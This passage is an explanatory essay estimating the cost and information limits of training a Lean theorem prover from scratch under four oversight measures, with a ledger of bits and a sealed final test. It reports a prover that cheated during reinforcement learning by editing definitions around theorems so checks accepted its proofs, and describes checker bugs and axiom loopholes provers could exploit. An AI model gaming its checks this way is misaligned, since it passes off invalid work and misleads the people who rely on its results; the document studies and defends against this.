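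## The four measures applied to a theorem-proving system

Theorem proving suits the four measures better than most subjects because a program can check the results. Suppose a laboratory trains a system from scratch to prove theorems in Lean and applies all four measures throughout its development. The numbers of candidates, reports and repairs in this example are also hypothetical.

The closest real systems are small. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an agent that started with random weights and only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It learned by trying to prove conjectures it generated itself. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes a system that looks for useful theorems using only three axioms and one rule of inference.

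DeepMind's AlphaProof is much larger and provides better evidence about cost, but it did not start from scratch. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) reports that AlphaProof learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from human-written proofs. A prover without this preparation might need far more training to reach the same level, or might never reach it.

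### Choosing the problems

The hypothetical team needs a large supply of theorems for training. Hubert and colleagues had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. People had written those problems, and Gemini had learned from human text, so the team instead writes a program to generate statements. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that systems that set their own problems tend to produce artificially complex theorems of little fundamental importance. They propose a measure of how varied the theorems are and a way to generate theorems that increases it. If the team adopts such a method before training, nobody has to pick out the statements that look interesting.

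The generator still needs mathematical concepts to combine, and it takes them from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean. Mathlib reflects human interests before any selection begins. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that Mathlib defines limits unusually abstractly so that one definition covers several cases that textbooks treat separately. Its contributors also decide which concepts to include. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, needed 251 extra files of definitions and supporting results that Mathlib lacked. A prover that never sees a human proof could still learn from Mathlib which ideas people have found useful.

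The information bound does not count any of this. The team could start from bare axioms, as Minimo did, but would then have to build most of modern mathematics before it could state the theorems people want proved. The team therefore accepts Mathlib's definitions and theorems, leaves its human-written proofs out of training, and lists Mathlib in the ledger as part of the initial design.

### Fixing the score and the checker

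Each candidate's score is the number of theorems it proves out of 1,000 newly generated statements. The team also has to fix how much computing each theorem gets, because this affects the score. AlphaProof proved 33.2% of a set of past Olympiad problems with two minutes per problem on one TPU, a chip that Google designed for AI. It proved 43.7% with 12 hours per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of extra training for each problem. It would have met a pass mark of 50% only in the last case.

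A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level and cites the bug that DeepSeek's smaller prover exploited. The team adds comparator, a tool from the Lean community that enforces a conservative list of axioms and bans some risky commands.

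A plan that commits to one version of Lean also keeps that version's bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator protected its users from that bug but, according to Lean's notice six days later, not from the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept. The cause was a flaw outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text, that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

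The team therefore commits in advance to installing every correction of this kind and rechecking all its stored proofs. Rechecking takes little compute compared with training. The decision to upgrade usually depends on events outside the project rather than on anyone's opinion of a candidate.

The team also keeps a second checker out of training, and must make sure it does not share the kernel's faults. According to the Lean developers, quoted by skybrian, a checker called lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because part of it is a port of the kernel's code. Nanoda, by contrast, is an independent program. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 describe other kernel bugs that got past comparator unless people also used an external checker such as nanoda. The team reserves an up-to-date copy of nanoda for the final test.

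### Training candidates and releasing results

In each of 12 rounds, the team trains eight small candidates. A program tests them, releases only the name of the winner, and varies the winner's settings at random to produce the next eight. The generator supplies new test statements for every round, so the team does not need a reusable holdout. After the last round, the team freezes the winning recipe and uses it to train one full-size system.

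A separate team of inspectors may read any proof and look inside any network. At 40 scheduled points, they tell the developers only whether to stop or continue. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a mathematician supervising an AI agent while it wrote Lean proofs spent about 20 minutes a day reviewing its progress. At that rate, inspecting eight candidates would take about two hours and 40 minutes a day.

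The team needs inspectors partly because the score misses some faults. A generated statement has no human original to misrepresent, but its conditions can contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a candidate could prove such a theorem without doing any useful mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this fault in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. They also ran automated checks on 13 versions of five popular sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks certified 398 faults, including repeats across versions. About half involved axioms in the problem files, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

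The hypothetical team can run similar checks on its generator's output. But a program can remove only the contradictions it finds, and a strong candidate might find others.

### Handling failures

If the inspectors stop a round, or the winner scores below a preset mark, the engineers must choose from 16 responses that they wrote down before training, rather than study the failed proofs and rewrite some code as they would in ordinary development. These responses might include returning to an earlier saved version, making smaller adjustments at each training step, banning a command, removing one kind of generated problem, abandoning the round, or changing nothing. The engineers may respond only at 30 scheduled points, because the timing of a repair could otherwise convey extra information.

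Sometimes none of the listed responses will work. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a prover with 560 billion parameters, built on a general language model. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems suddenly rose. The team's checks made sure that the theorem itself was unchanged, but the model had learned to cheat by editing the definitions and commands around it. The team wrote a program to detect this kind of cheating by analysing the structure of each proof, then resumed training from step 80.

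On 1,024 training problems, the original checks accepted 97.6% of the cheating model's proofs, but only 27.9% also passed the new check. For the repaired model, the figures were 68.6% and 48.7%. A program that selected candidates by the original checks would therefore have chosen the cheating model, even though it produced fewer valid proofs.

Few developers would have thought to include "write a new program to analyse Lean proofs" in a list of 16 responses. If the run had returned to step 80 without that program, the model would probably have found the same loophole again. In this position, the hypothetical team could abandon the run, or send the suspicious proofs to the checker's maintainers, who could repair the checker without telling the developers how the candidate had cheated. The developers would learn nothing about anyone's taste from such a repair, but it would still need an entry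 in the ledger, and it would not help if the fault were in the prover.

### One sealed final test

The final test should use human judgment, because the laboratory wants to know whether the system can prove theorems that people care about. Once the full-size system is finished, an outside evaluator draws 100 statements at random from the 2,923 solved research problems in *Formal Conjectures*, excluding any already proved in Mathlib. The prover has read no mathematical papers, so the test can use problems with published solutions, and the laboratory does not have to pay mathematicians to write secret ones.

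Some of the statements will be wrong. People with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, but the project has still had to correct 291 statements. An audit of a fixed sample of 100, drawn from several categories, found 14 that did not match the original problem:

| Fault | Number | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different meaning, but at least as hard | 7 | Little |
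| Impossible to prove as written | 4 | Lowers it |
| Weaker than intended | 3 | May raise it |

With these faults, a pass mark of 60 out of 100 would in effect be 60 out of 96. Older tests have similar problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 unprovable statements in a widely used set of competition problems.

Impossible statements can hide a prover's real ability. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that two provers had failed to prove. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Weak statements are harder to notice, because a success attracts less suspicion than a failure. The same researchers report that nobody noticed that a version of Erdős Problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different fault in the same statement, an unintended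 extra assumption, but adds that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

Reviewers therefore compare each statement with the original problem before the test. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, checking the main statements and definitions took about five minutes per problem. At that rate, three reviewers each checking the same 100 problems would spend 25 hours in total, though a thorough review would probably take longer, given the 14 faults in the audited sample.

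After the test, the reviewers may disallow the proof of a statement that turns out to be too weak, but they may not give credit for a statement that is impossible to prove. They save corrections for the next test, as *Formal Conjectures* does with its frozen sets. The inspectors can then use the last of their 40 reports to veto the finished system.

### Filling in the ledger

Choosing one of eight candidates conveys at most 3 bits, and choosing one of 16 repairs conveys at most 4, by the same bound that applied to Chatbot Arena. The figures in the left-hand column are based on the assumption that each unrestricted code change compresses to 2,000 bits.

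| Entry in the ledger | Number | Limit with free-form repairs | Limit with a preset list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices among eight candidates | 12 | 36 bits | 36 bits |
| Stop-or-continue reports | 40 | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Repairs | 30 | 60,000 bits | 120 bits |
| Sealed final test, pass or fail | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total | | 60,077 bits | 197 bits |

Unrestricted debugging accounts for more than 99.8% of the larger total, though most of those bits would concern programming. Hiding scores and shortening inspectors' reports therefore barely lower the limit unless the team also restricts repairs.

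A longer list would add little. With 1,024 possible repairs instead of 16, each choice would convey at most 10 bits, and all 30 would convey at most 300. The hard part is thinking of 1,024 useful repairs in advance. Exceptions to the list would add far more. If the team replaced one listed repair with a free-form change of 2,000 bits, the total would rise from 197 bits to 2,193.

### A strict version and a cheap version

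AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. To estimate the cost of a similar project, suppose that a TPU costs $1 an hour, that a small candidate needs 1% as much computing as the full-size system, and that each employee costs $300,000 a year. Suppose also that ten developers would need a year to complete the project without any of the four measures. Training 96 small candidates and one full-size system would then cost about $3.8 million, and salaries would add $3 million.

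The strict version uses all four measures and the preset list. If a quarter of the 30 failures have no suitable response on the list, and each of those forces the team to repeat a round, the repeated rounds cost about $1.2 million. The team should also budget $1.9 million for a second full-size run, because it cannot freely repair a large system that fails partway through training.

Debugging would also be slower. If each failure takes three extra working days because the developers cannot see what went wrong, 30 failures add 18 weeks. Repeated rounds add seven or eight weeks if each takes a week. The project would then last about 18 months instead of 12, and the delay would cost $1.5 million in developers' salaries. Two evaluators and two inspectors would cost another $1.8 million over the 18 months.

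The cheap version keeps only the ledger, the sealed final test and the veto. Developers can see every result during development and can repair the system however they like, but they cannot see the final test. One half-time employee could maintain the ledger for about $150,000 a year.

The cost of the final test depends on how much computing each problem gets. Testing 100 problems would cost $1,200 at 12 TPU-hours each, but $1.2 million at 500 TPU-days each. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on 492 conjectures, many of them still unsolved when the test began. Its budget is $50 or $200 per conjecture, so a full run would cost up to $24,600 or $98,400.

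| | Strict version | Cheap version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on information from selection | 197 bits | About 60,000 bits |
| Repeated training | $3.1 million | None planned |
| Separate staff | $1.8 million | $0.15 million |
| Added delay | About six months, costing $1.5 million | A few days |
| Total added cost | $6.4 million, or 94% | About $0.15 million, or 2% |

These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the versions differ by much more than that. The cheap version would also have handled a case like Meituan's better. Its developers would have seen the sudden rise in the success rate, investigated it and written the new check. If they had missed the problem, the sealed test could still have exposed it, as long as the evaluator's checks were stricter than those used in training. Under the strict version, the inspectors might have stopped the run, but the developers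 would have had no listed way to repair it.

For a laboratory that mainly wants trustworthy proofs, the cheap version therefore looks like much better value. The strict version makes sense only if the laboratory's main aim is to keep information about people out of the system. Even then, Mathlib probably contains far more information about human interests than the 60,000 bits the strict version is meant to remove, so the laboratory would first need to replace or simplify the library.

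A laboratory could also keep the preset list but let its developers see all the development results. Each repair would still convey at most 4 bits, because the developers could respond only by choosing an entry from the list. They could read the failed proofs, find the right entry sooner, and avoid much of the 18-week delay. Someone else would still need to hold the final test, and the developers still could not make the right repair if it was missing from the list.
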